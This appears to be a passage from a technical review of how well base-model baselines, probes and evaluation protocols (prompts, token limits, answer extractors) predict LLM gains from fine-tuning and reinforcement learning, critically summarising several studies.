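A high rank correlation doesn't show that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Yu and colleagues used an automated rubric to audit 1,682 software questions from APTBench, an earlier test for base models, and judged 43.2% of them invalid. In one question, two options had identical text but only one counted as correct. Yet APTBench's average on software questions has a rank correlation of 0.879 with the ten models' results after training, slightly above Patch MCQ's. Of APTBench's 19 component scores, the one with the highest correlation, 0.988, measures word overlap with reference answers in Chinese research tasks. Luck probably contributed to that figure, since it is the best of many. The models also differ in size, which can make almost any test look predictive. The study doesn't include model size as a baseline, so it doesn't show how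 much the probes add to a prediction based on size alone.

The outcomes are also hard to compare, because each laboratory used its own post-training recipe and scaffold. A laboratory that can train a strong base model is probably also good at post-training and building scaffolds. This would raise the correlation between baseline and outcome even if the base model's quality had no effect on the outcome.

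In one check that removes this problem, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on the same data for 1,000 steps and tested them with the same scaffold. Nemotron-3-Nano scored 28.5%, Nemotron-3-Super 53.1% and Qwen-3.5-35B 61.2%. With tasks from the SWE-Pro benchmark, all three probes ranked the models in this order. Three models have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match one time in six. The agreement between the probes adds little evidence, since they test the same models at the same points. With the DeepSWE tasks behind the main results, BPB and Patch MCQ each ranked one pair of the models in the wrong order.

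How well the baseline score predicts later results also depends on the scoring rule. Patch MCQ normally shows all four edits together. When Yu and colleagues scored each edit separately and took the one with the lowest BPB as the model's answer, ρ fell from 0.867 to 0.665 with the same questions, models and outcomes. Under this rule, the ten models score between 26.2% and 28.3%, where guessing would give 25%. With 756 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

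Even the rotation of the options affects the result. With only the original order of the options, Patch MCQ's published scores give ρ = 0.927, higher than with all four orders. The single order also ranks DeepSeek-V4-Pro first, and its post-trained version finishes first too. With rotation, Tencent's Hy3 ranks first, but its post-trained version finishes third, 2.6 points behind DeepSeek's. Rotation removes a real bias, so these results are not a reason to drop it. Ten models are too few to show which version of the test predicts better, and a researcher who tried several versions and kept the one with the highest correlation would overstate how well the probe works.

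Prefix-conditioned pass@K involves even more choices, because base models tend to continue the record instead of editing the code. On eight tasks, supplying the opening characters of the tool call raised the share of usable replies from 27% to 50%. Computing problems can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. One model scored zero while the server was overloaded and 0.347 on a clean rerun.

There is good evidence that these probes can rank very different base models, but weak evidence that they do it better than RepoBench or model size would.

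### Fifty models of one size

Ranking models that differ in only a few ways is a harder test. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) produced 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by changing its training objective and data. They fine-tuned each variant on common-sense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of variants, they checked whether a score from before fine-tuning predicted which model would do better afterwards.

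One of their predictors was perplexity, the usual measure of progress during pre-training. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that predicts text well has a low perplexity. As models get larger, their perplexity falls and their results after fine-tuning tend to improve. Among models of one size, perplexity did worse than a coin toss. These are the shares of pairs that three predictors got wrong:

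| Predictor | Common sense | Retrieved documents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.4% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Score on retrieved-document questions, with five examples in the prompt | 31.3% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| Classifier trained on five scores | 24.7% | 27.3% | 24.7% |

The classifier takes five scores for each model in a pair and predicts which model will do better. Zeng and colleagues trained it on pairs from 60% of the variants, tested it on pairs from the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

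Because perplexity had an error rate of 69.4% on common sense, always choosing the model with the worse perplexity would be right 69.4% of the time, about as often as choosing by the five-example score. Zeng and colleagues suspect that their classifier uses this reversed relationship. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that perplexity tests next-token prediction, which some variants were trained on throughout, while others were trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which earlier research found useful for fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on missing stretches instead, choosing by it was correct in 61% to 70% of pairs. Decisive-Action BPB is closely related to ordinary perplexity, so its success with NVIDIA's ten models may not carry over to models of one size.

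A model's baseline score on a task can also be a poor predictor of its score on that task after fine-tuning, and a baseline on a different task can predict it better. The variant with the higher score on memory questions before fine-tuning also scored higher on them afterwards in only 46.7% of pairs. The variant with the higher initial score on retrieved-document questions did better on memory questions afterwards in 70.4% of pairs. Zeng and colleagues don't settle why.

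The classifier makes far more errors when the two models are close. Its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing in the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences after fine-tuning, and about 90% in the fifth with the largest. A developer would have had to fine-tune the top seven or eight candidates to be certain of keeping the best variant, which would still cost less than fine-tuning every candidate. The effect of these differences also helps explain why NVIDIA's results look better. Patch MCQ gets only 6 of the 45 pairs of base models wrong (13%), but many of those pairs are tens of points apart.

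### Versions of one model before reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues found two ways in which scores after fine-tuning can mislead a developer who is choosing between fine-tuned versions of one model for reinforcement learning. One is the preference for short, easy examples described earlier. The other is that repetition can raise the score without helping later training. Training on the same examples eight times gave a better score after fine-tuning than training on them twice, but a clearly worse score after reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning raised the score substantially without improving the result after reinforcement learning, and too much fine-tuning made that result worse.

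Kang and colleagues propose two substitutes for the ordinary score, pass@1: pass@64 and the model's loss on examples held out from fine-tuning. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts those examples. When a model trains repeatedly on the same training examples, this loss eventually rises even while the test score improves.

The case for pass@64 is based on how the training works. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the ones that earn more reward than the others. If the answers are all wrong or all right, GRPO learns nothing from that problem. Suppose one model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but pass@64 is 30% for the first and almost 100% for the second. Only the second model produces the mix of right and wrong answers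 that GRPO learns from.

Kang and colleagues report these rank correlations with the score after reinforcement learning, averaged over seven mathematics tests:

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and repetitions | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and repetitions | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
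| Which examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss was unusable when the examples varied, because each version's held-out set came from its own training data and some sets were easier than others.

Predicting the versions' actual scores was less reliable than predicting their order. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the versions and used it to predict the other half. For Mistral with varying amounts of data, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation on average, with a standard error of 32 points over repeated splits. The study leaves Qwen3 out of these calculations because its versions' final scores were so close. That is reasonable, since a predictor can't rank outcomes that barely differ, but it means the table covers only the models for which the choice of fine-tuning mattered. Each outcome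 is also the best result from several training runs and checkpoints, which favours lucky runs. Even so, pass@64 predicted better than pass@1 in all four comparisons.

A developer could also start the reinforcement learning and extrapolate from the first results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the settings, the code and the first 20% of each of 682 training runs. Forecasts were scored on a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast. On reinforcement learning reward curves, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

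### Fit between model and task

Pass@k before training may also explain a surprising result from reinforcement learning. Several groups had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens only when the model already has a high pass@k on the task before training, which they call "model-task alignment".

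They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different rewards and tested them on mathematics and logic. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and test | Prior fit | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Rewards for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
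| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, BBH | Weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |

Correct rewards helped in every case. Qwen went from 1.5% to 42.6% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, so a baseline near zero doesn't rule out a large gain. Rewards for wrong answers helped only where the model's prior fit to the task was strong, and random rewards mostly followed the same pattern. The ordinary baseline score would not have predicted this, because Qwen started higher on BBH, a test of multi-step reasoning, than on the Operation part of KOR-Bench, but bad rewards hurt it on BBH and helped it on Operation.

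Another explanation is that Qwen's pre-training data included the test questions, so almost any further training would bring out memorised answers. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving each model the beginning of a question and checking whether it could complete the text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of them, which is strong evidence that many were in its training data. Neither Qwen nor Llama completed any of the Operation questions exactly. Bad rewards still helped both models on Operation, so the effect doesn't require memorised questions.

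Prior fit may not be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues sort the cases into strong and weak fit without giving a cut-off for pass@k, so another researcher could sort them differently. Their other example of strong fit without memorised questions, the Counterfactual part of KOR-Bench, gives mixed results. Random rewards raised Qwen's score there from 17.2% to 30.8%, but rewards for wrong answers lowered it to 12.8%. Llama's score hardly changed with random rewards and fell slightly with rewards for wrong answers.

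The test protocol may explain part of the effect. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for using the right answer format, and its MATH-500 score rose to 55.3%, almost as high as with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. All three kinds of training may have taught Qwen to write its answers in a form that the answer extractor could read. Even a reward for wrong answers could teach this, because a program has to find an answer before it can mark it wrong. Format can't explain the whole effect, though, because on the Operation questions Qwen reached only 37.2% with the format reward, compared with 53.6% with random rewards.

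### Gains on single questions

A developer may also want to know which questions a model will improve on, for example to choose training problems. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) collected eight post-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of them produced by different groups with different data and methods. Duan tested them on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems, usually with 256 answers per problem from each base model and 64 from each post-trained version. The main analysis covers problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts, which left 156 problems for the DeepSeek model and 249 for the Qwen model.

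A weak correlation between a predictor and the gains could mean that the predictor is poor, or that the gains are mostly chance. Duan separates the two with a noise ceiling. Suppose that a training run's gain on a problem is s + d, where s is the part that all runs share and d is particular to the run. If the d's are independent, averaging over m runs leaves s unchanged and divides the variance of d by m. The reliability of the average gain is then

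R = var(s) / (var(s) + var(d)/m).

Even a predictor equal to s would correlate with the average gain at only √R, the noise ceiling, because the average still contains some of d. A predictor with a correlation of ρ therefore explains a fraction ρ²/R of the variation it could explain.

Nobody can observe s directly, so Duan estimates R from the agreement between runs. The runs are divided into two halves, and the average gains in one half are correlated with those in the other. Averaging over all such divisions gives r. Each half contains fewer runs than the full set, so r is too low, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

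R = 2r / (1 + r).

If r is 0.68, for example, R is 0.81 and the noise ceiling is 0.90.

Using only runs with no common lineage, Duan found noise ceilings of 0.89 for the DeepSeek model and 0.90 for the Qwen model. The part of the gains shared across runs accounts for only 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for DeepSeek and 36% for Qwen, but averaging over runs increases its share. For Qwen, with eight independent runs, the first formula gives R = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64/8) = 0.82 and a ceiling of 0.90, as Duan reports. For DeepSeek, with five runs, it gives a ceiling of 0.81, below the reported 0.89.

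The higher figure may be inflated because every run's gain subtracts the same baseline. If the base model happened to score below its true pass rate on a problem, all the runs seem to improve on it, and their agreement looks stronger than it is. For a problem with a true pass rate of 5%, a baseline from 256 answers has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which matters because the Qwen runs' average gains ranged from only 1.5 to 7.6 points. Duan repeated the analysis with independent baselines for the two halves. The ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84, so most of the agreement doesn't come from the shared baseline.

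The shared part depends on both the base model and the problem. On 152 problems that both base models sometimes solved, the average gains of the DeepSeek runs and the Qwen runs correlated at only 0.25. Labels for each problem's topic, number of steps and other features explained almost none of the DeepSeek model's gains.

Signals available before training predicted gains only moderately well. A problem's baseline pass rate correlated with the average gain at 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for the Qwen model. The pass rate of a larger model from the same family correlated more strongly, at 0.52 and 0.45. After division by the noise ceiling, the best signals accounted for 30% and 24% of the explainable variation, and combining all the signals didn't help. A developer who picks training problems by baseline pass rate therefore uses little of the information that exists.

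The gains of a post-trained version that already exists predict a new run better. Duan held out one run at a time and compared three predictors of its gains:

| Predictor | DeepSeek model, same baseline | DeepSeek model, independent baselines | Qwen model, same baseline | Qwen model, independent baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of one existing version | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
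| Pass rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

An existing post-trained version has an advantage because its gains already include s, along with effects particular to its own training, while a signal from the base model is only indirect evidence of s. Part of the apparent advantage came from the common baseline, and with independent baselines the lead over the larger model shrinks to 0.09 and 0.07. Pooling several versions helps, at least for the DeepSeek model, where the correlation with a held-out run rose from 0.54 with one other run to 0.66 with four. These two correlations are somewhat optimistic because they include related runs. The method also can't be used for a base model that nobody has post-trained yet.

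Sampling dozens of answers per problem is slow, and activation probes are a faster alternative. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on OLMo3-7B's internal activations to predict whether the model would solve a question, which cut an evaluation from about an hour to three minutes. Probes trained on earlier checkpoints also worked on later ones, but they predict only the performance of the checkpoint being tested, not its gains from future training.

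Predicting gains is much harder than predicting later pass rates. For the DeepSeek model, Duan gives the correlations of the baseline pass rate with both:

| Baseline pass rate | Correlation with later pass rate | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Above 50% | 0.90 | −0.79 |

The baseline appears to predict later pass rates very well, especially on easy problems, where scores start near the maximum and have little room to rise.

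Answer format can make gains look more predictable than they are. The Qwen model often failed to finish with a boxed answer, and training corrected this. Duan therefore left out problems on which more than a quarter of the base model's responses had no final answer, leaving 249 of the 395 for the main analysis. With all 395 problems, the shared part accounts for 87% of the variation in a single run's gains, compared with 36% in the main analysis. Much of the difference probably arises because the runs all learned to finish their answers in the same way.

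## How prompts, token limits and answer reading change the baseline

Post-training teaches a model how to take a test as well as how to solve the problems in it. A base model may ignore the format specified in the prompt, keep writing until it runs out of tokens, or put its answer where the extractor doesn't search. These errors lower its baseline score. Later training usually corrects them, so a better prompt or extractor could have produced part of the gain without training.

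### Why base models lose the most

Developers post-train a model on pairs of instructions and responses, using a fixed set of symbols called a chat template to mark where each begins. Chan and colleagues point out that in this data a successful response always follows the response marker, so the model learns to write one there. A base model has probably never seen these markers, and after a question and its answer it may well go on to write another question.

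In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its attempts when given about 8,000 tokens per mathematics problem. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning failed to finish only 2% and 3%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 3.3% for the same base model and 57.5% for Qwen's own post-trained version on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test. That difference can't be due entirely to mathematical ability, because a model that rarely finishes its answers rarely gets credit.

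Giving a base model and a post-trained model the same prompt can make the comparison unfair. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that post-trained models do best with a mathematics prompt inside their chat template, while the Qwen2.5-Math base models may do better with the bare question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that the prompt format can shift Qwen-Math's baseline substantially.

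*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) shows how a chat template that lowers the baseline can produce a gain. Reinforcement learning with random rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but the score only approached what the untrained model got without the template under greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token). The same training hardly helped the post-trained version, which had already learned its template.

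### Seven papers with low baselines

In 2025, several papers reported that language models improved at reasoning after reinforcement learning with random rewards, with a single training problem, or with the model's own confidence as the reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven of them in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. In most of the papers, the untrained model's score was well below the one in Qwen's own releases or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised tests, and in quite a few, the trained model scored below that better-measured baseline. Chandak and colleagues blame the low baselines on ordinary settings: the answer format, the answer extractor, the temperature, the token limit, and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

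Two of the papers show the size of the effect. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, and another paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The table compares their MATH-500 scores, in per cent, with Hochlehnert and colleagues' baselines. Scores for the 7B model are rounded.

| Training | Model | Reported baseline | Re-measured baseline | Reported score after training | Reported gain | Gain over the re-measured baseline |
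|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for format only | 7B | 49 | 64 | 65 | 16 | 1 |
| Random rewards | 7B | 49 | 64 | 70 | 21 | 6 |
| Correct rewards | 7B | 49 | 64 | 78 | 29 | 14 |
| Correct rewards on one problem | 1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

With the better baseline, a reward for format adds almost nothing, and random rewards add 6 points instead of 21. Correct rewards still add a lot, even when the model trains on a single problem.

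The weak point of this argument is that the last column subtracts a score under one protocol from a score under another. If the better protocol would also raise the trained models' scores, the true gains are larger than those in the column. Checking this would mean testing the untrained and trained models the same way, which requires the trained models or their outputs. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release both.

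Hochlehnert and colleagues ran such a test on other models trained from the same two base models with correct rewards. Three versions of the 7B model gained between 12 and 15 points on MATH-500, and a version of the 1.5B model gained 22. These figures agree closely with the last column, so the correction looks about right for correct rewards, but the test doesn't cover random rewards.

The better baselines are uncertain too. For the 1.5B model, the standard deviation over three runs was 5.5 points, so the standard error of the average is about 3 points. For the 7B model, Qwen's report gives 55.4%, but on the full MATH test and with four worked examples in the prompt. Two other reinforcement learning papers, *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero*, report 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500, close to the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found. Chandak and colleagues accept that comparing a trained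 model without worked examples to a base model with them isn't fully fair, but they argue that training should at least beat something as easy as adding a few examples to the prompt.

Low baselines are not the only possible explanation for why useless rewards seem to work. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), three others have not been ruled out: a detail of the training method that amplifies the model's existing habits, test questions in the training data, and the general strength of the model. Unlike Qwen, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Low baselines could explain this difference only if the test protocol lowered Qwen's scores more than the others'. The template result in *Reasoning or Memorization?* makes this plausible for Qwen2.5-Math, but confirming it would require testing each model family with its own best prompt.

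### Settings that change the score of an unchanged model

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much each setting matters by varying one at a time on nine post-trained models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used MATH-500 and two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). One more correct answer on AIME adds 3.3 points.

| What changed | Largest change reported |
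|---|---|
| Random seed, which determines the random choice of tokens (20 runs) | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature, between 0 and 1 | 15 points |
| Nucleus sampling threshold, between 0 and 1 | 8 points |
| Computer cluster (five compared) | 8 points on AIME for a 1.5B model, 6 for a 7B model |
| Evaluation software (two programs compared) | 4.5 points on AIME for one model, none for another |

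The paper describes the effect of the seed as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is probably the difference between the best and worst runs. Independent attempts at 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, as calculated earlier. Most of the paper's own values for AIME are between 3 and 7.

Chance also inflates the differences in other rows of the table. Hardware can have a real effect, because different chips round intermediate results differently, and one changed token can alter everything after it. But even if the five clusters were identical, the best and worst would differ by about 4 points on average, assuming each score was an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 4.5-point difference between evaluation programs, 22.2% against 17.7%, comes from averages of only three runs and could easily be due to chance.

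Published results differ in many of these settings at once. In the papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, token limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of runs on AIME ranged from 1 to 64. They recommend at least ten runs on small tests, a long token limit, the right chat template, and a temperature tuned for each model. Tuning prevents a single temperature from favouring one of the models, but choosing the temperature with the best score on 30 problems also selects for luck, so the tuning should use different problems from the final test.

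They then re-tested published models in this standardised way. One group started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The developers of Open-RS, three further-trained versions of this model, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-test on AIME 2024, the starting model scored 28.7% and the three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none of them a significant improvement. Among other groups' versions of the same model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024.

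Models trained directly from Qwen base models improved significantly on several tests, even against the better baselines that a careful protocol gives. The distilled model may have gained less because it could already finish and format a solution, but its fine-tuning had also taught it mathematics that the base models still had to learn.

### One set of answers, two extractors

Changing a prompt or temperature means running the model again, which mixes the effect of the setting with random variation between runs. Lyu (2026) avoids this in *Same Answer, New Box* by keeping the model's text and changing only the extractor that reads the answer from it.

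One question from the science test ARC-Challenge asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version that another group trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning ends with B in a box, using the typesetting command that mathematics tests usually require for final answers. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that recognizes only boxed answers gives credit only to the trained model.

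Lyu had both models answer 500 ARC-Challenge questions and scored the answers with an extractor copied from public code, which reads only boxed answers. The measured gain was 30.6 points. Lyu then scored the same text with a "fixed extractor", which applies one broader set of rules to both models. It looks for an option letter in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is" or "Answer:", then on a line of its own, and finally after "option" or "choice". If it finds nothing, it marks the answer wrong instead of skipping the question, because skipping hard questions would raise the score. With this extractor, the gain was 9.8 points.

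The difference is what Lyu calls the format gain:

D = g_rep − g_fix = 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points.

Here g_rep is the gain measured with the public extractor, and g_fix is the gain with the fixed extractor. The format share, D / g_rep, is 68% in this example.

The full study covers seven pairs of base and trained models, eight tests, two prompts and nine public extractors. A "comparison" is one pair on one test with one prompt and one public extractor. The main result concerns three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Lyu kept the comparisons in which the public extractor reported a clearly positive gain and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's answers, at similar rates. That left 46 comparisons from four pairs. The average gain was 22.5 points under the public extractors and 4.0 under the fixed one. To pool them, Lyu adds up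 the gains before dividing, so that a comparison with a tiny gain can't dominate:

ΣD / Σg_rep = 849.2 / 1,032.8 = 82%.

Keeping only clear gains could over-represent the comparisons in which the public extractor made the largest errors. This selection matters little here, because the share is still 79% across all 100 comparisons that the fixed extractor could read.

This happens because the base models put their answers in a box less often than the trained models do. Among the readable answers on these three tests, 27% of the base models' responses contain a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, two tests with free-form mathematical answers, both kinds of model use a box at least 96% of the time, and the box-only extractors show almost no format gain. The same extractor can therefore read a base model's answers accurately on mathematics but poorly on general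 knowledge.

Lyu's own extractor could also be wrong, so two language models read a sample of 2,720 responses and a third settled their disagreements. These readers saw the question, the options and the response, but not the correct answer or which model wrote the response. Where the fixed extractor found a letter, the readers found the same one 98.6% of the time. They also found answers that the extractor missed, and more of these were correct for the trained models, which lowers the format share from 82% to 77%. The sample is too small to show whether the two shares differ. All three readers were Claude models and may share mistakes, and no person has checked the responses.

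Even the fixed extractor probably overstates the gain in the ARC-Challenge example. These are the gains that five extractors found in the same 1,000 responses:

| Extractor | Where it reads the answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | The last box | 30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box, otherwise the start of the response | 30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a clearly stated answer | 9.8 |
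| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, otherwise letters in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The fixed extractor missed many of the base model's answers that gave the full option on its own line. When language models were used to read the answers, both models scored 90% on 80 of these questions, so the training may not have improved accuracy here.

### Where the format gain is small or reversed

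The result doesn't hold for the largest pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with the DAPO method. Its format share is 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt asks for a box, this base model uses one 99% of the time, compared with 42% for the smaller base models in the main result. When the prompt doesn't ask, the trained model rarely uses one either. Before running this test, Lyu said that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. But the pair also comes from a different laboratory and was trained with a different method, so size may not be the reason.

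Lyu doesn't offer 82% as an estimate for published gains. The prompts are Lyu's own, and most of the extractors come from mathematics projects that don't use them on these tests. The two box-only extractors run the same algorithm and contribute 89% of the pooled gain. For Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, the format share is 56%. The four pairs also come from one family of releases and only three base models. The problem could still affect published results, since at least 13 of the 17 comparable results Lyu surveyed came from extractors reading generated text.

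The share also depends on the prompt. For one pair on MMLU, it is 88% and 86% under the two main prompts but 31% under a prompt from an earlier pilot. With the pilot prompt, 45% of the base model's responses and 24% of the trained model's had no readable answer. When the models did answer, their accuracies were almost equal, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Training had mostly taught the model to commit to an answer. This raises the score under the fixed extractor and is a real gain for someone who needs an answer, but it is little evidence of what the model knows.

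Training can also make answers harder to extract. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers away from the places that Lyu's extractor checks. On 100 questions, the score fell 19 points with the fixed extractor, did not change with the MATH extractor, and rose 5 points with Open-Reasoner-Zero's. Among the answers that the fixed extractor could read, the trained model was about as accurate as the base model.

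The choice of extraction rule can also change how fully post-trained models rank. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models on MMLU. Qwen3-8B ranked first under two rules and Qwen3-14B under two others, ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B. Jo and colleagues then gave each model its own reasoning back and had it continue after the word "Answer:". This beat each model's best rule by 1.2 points for the 8B and 14B models and by 5.0 points for the 32B model, which moved into first place. The extra step could have let a model change its answer, but when people read the reasoning in 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, they sided with the regenerated answer far more often.

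### Token limits and crossing curves

The same token limit can also hurt one model more than another. This matters when comparing the pass@k of a base model with that of the same model after reinforcement learning. The training usually raises pass@1, but the base model sometimes overtakes the trained model when both get many attempts. Many researchers interpret such a crossing as a sign that the training only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

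A token limit can hide a crossing, in which the trained model leads at one attempt but the base model leads at 100. Suppose that on a hard problem the base model succeeds in 2% of attempts and the trained model in 1%. Then pass@100 is 87% for the base model and 63% for the trained one. If the limit cuts off three quarters of the base model's correct solutions but none of the trained model's, the base model's success rate falls to 0.5% and its pass@100 to 39%, which puts the trained model ahead. A limit that mostly cuts off the trained model's solutions to hard problems can also create a crossing. The trained model still leads at one attempt because of easier problems, but it falls behind at 100.

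Yang tested DeepScaleR against its starting model, the distilled 1.5B model, on the same 1,000 problems with three token limits:

| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at 1 attempt | Its lead at the most attempts tested | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (64 attempts) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (256 attempts) | Visible, but could be chance |
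| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (64 attempts) | Statistically supported |

More than half of DeepScaleR's lead over the starting model with one attempt disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish their answers. Truncation can also reverse a comparison. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens cut off half of the starting model's answers and 61% to 82% of the answers from DeepScaleR and ProRL, another trained model. Both trained models then did worse than the starting model at every number of attempts up to 64, although they had done better with one attempt when the limit was 8,000 tokens.

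A crossing on a graph can also be luck. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k use the same answers, so their errors rise and fall together, and separate error bars at each k can't show that a lead really turns into a loss. Yang therefore analyses the whole difference curve,

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model,

with both models tested on the same problems. (Yang's D is a difference between models, unlike Lyu's D, which is a difference between gains.) To estimate the uncertainty, Yang multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number, uses the same number for that problem at every k, and repeats the process 4,000 times. The result is a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. A crossing counts as supported only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

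Yang re-tested nine published models with limits between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one passed, and only narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing several models. The other crossings may still be real, because in simulations of ProRL with a 16,000-token limit, the test detected a real crossing of the expected size only 14% of the time.

For a cleaner test, Yang used a 32,000-token limit and 1,060 competition problems that don't appear in DeepScaleR's training set, with 128 attempts per problem. Two 1.5B models fell below their starting model as the number of attempts grew. DeepScaleR led by 7.6 points at one attempt but trailed by 2.0 at 128, and ProRL went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. The limit still cut off 7.8% of the starting model's answers and less than 1% of the two trained models' answers, but that puts the starting model at a disadvantage, so it can't explain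 why that model overtakes them. For two 7B models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, the results didn't support a loss at any number of attempts.

The real crossings come from a small group of problems, about 2% to 3% of those the starting model can sometimes solve, on which the trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer. More than 99% of these attempts end with a boxed answer, so format isn't the cause. The baseline is little help in predicting such cases. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts (11%), but ProRL solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. This difference appeared in both halves of ProRL's attempts, so it wasn't luck, and a better answer extractor would not have distinguished the two problems in advance.

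### What an under-read baseline predicts

When an extractor misses correct answers, the baseline forecasts a gain that better reading alone would deliver. Let A and B be a model's true accuracies before and after training, and let a and b be the shares of its correct answers that the extractor recognises at each point. If the extractor never marks a wrong answer as correct, then

reported gain = bB − aA = b(B − A) + (b − a)A.

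The term b(B − A) is the gain from better answers, and (b − a)A is the gain from the extractor recognising a larger share of the correct ones. Suppose training raises true accuracy from 60% to 65% and the recognised share from 50% to 95%. The reported score then rises from 30% to about 62%, a gain of nearly 32 points, of which better answers account for less than 5 and better recognition for 27. As in the earlier example of boxed answers on MATH, the protocol stays the same, but training changes how much it lowers the model's score.

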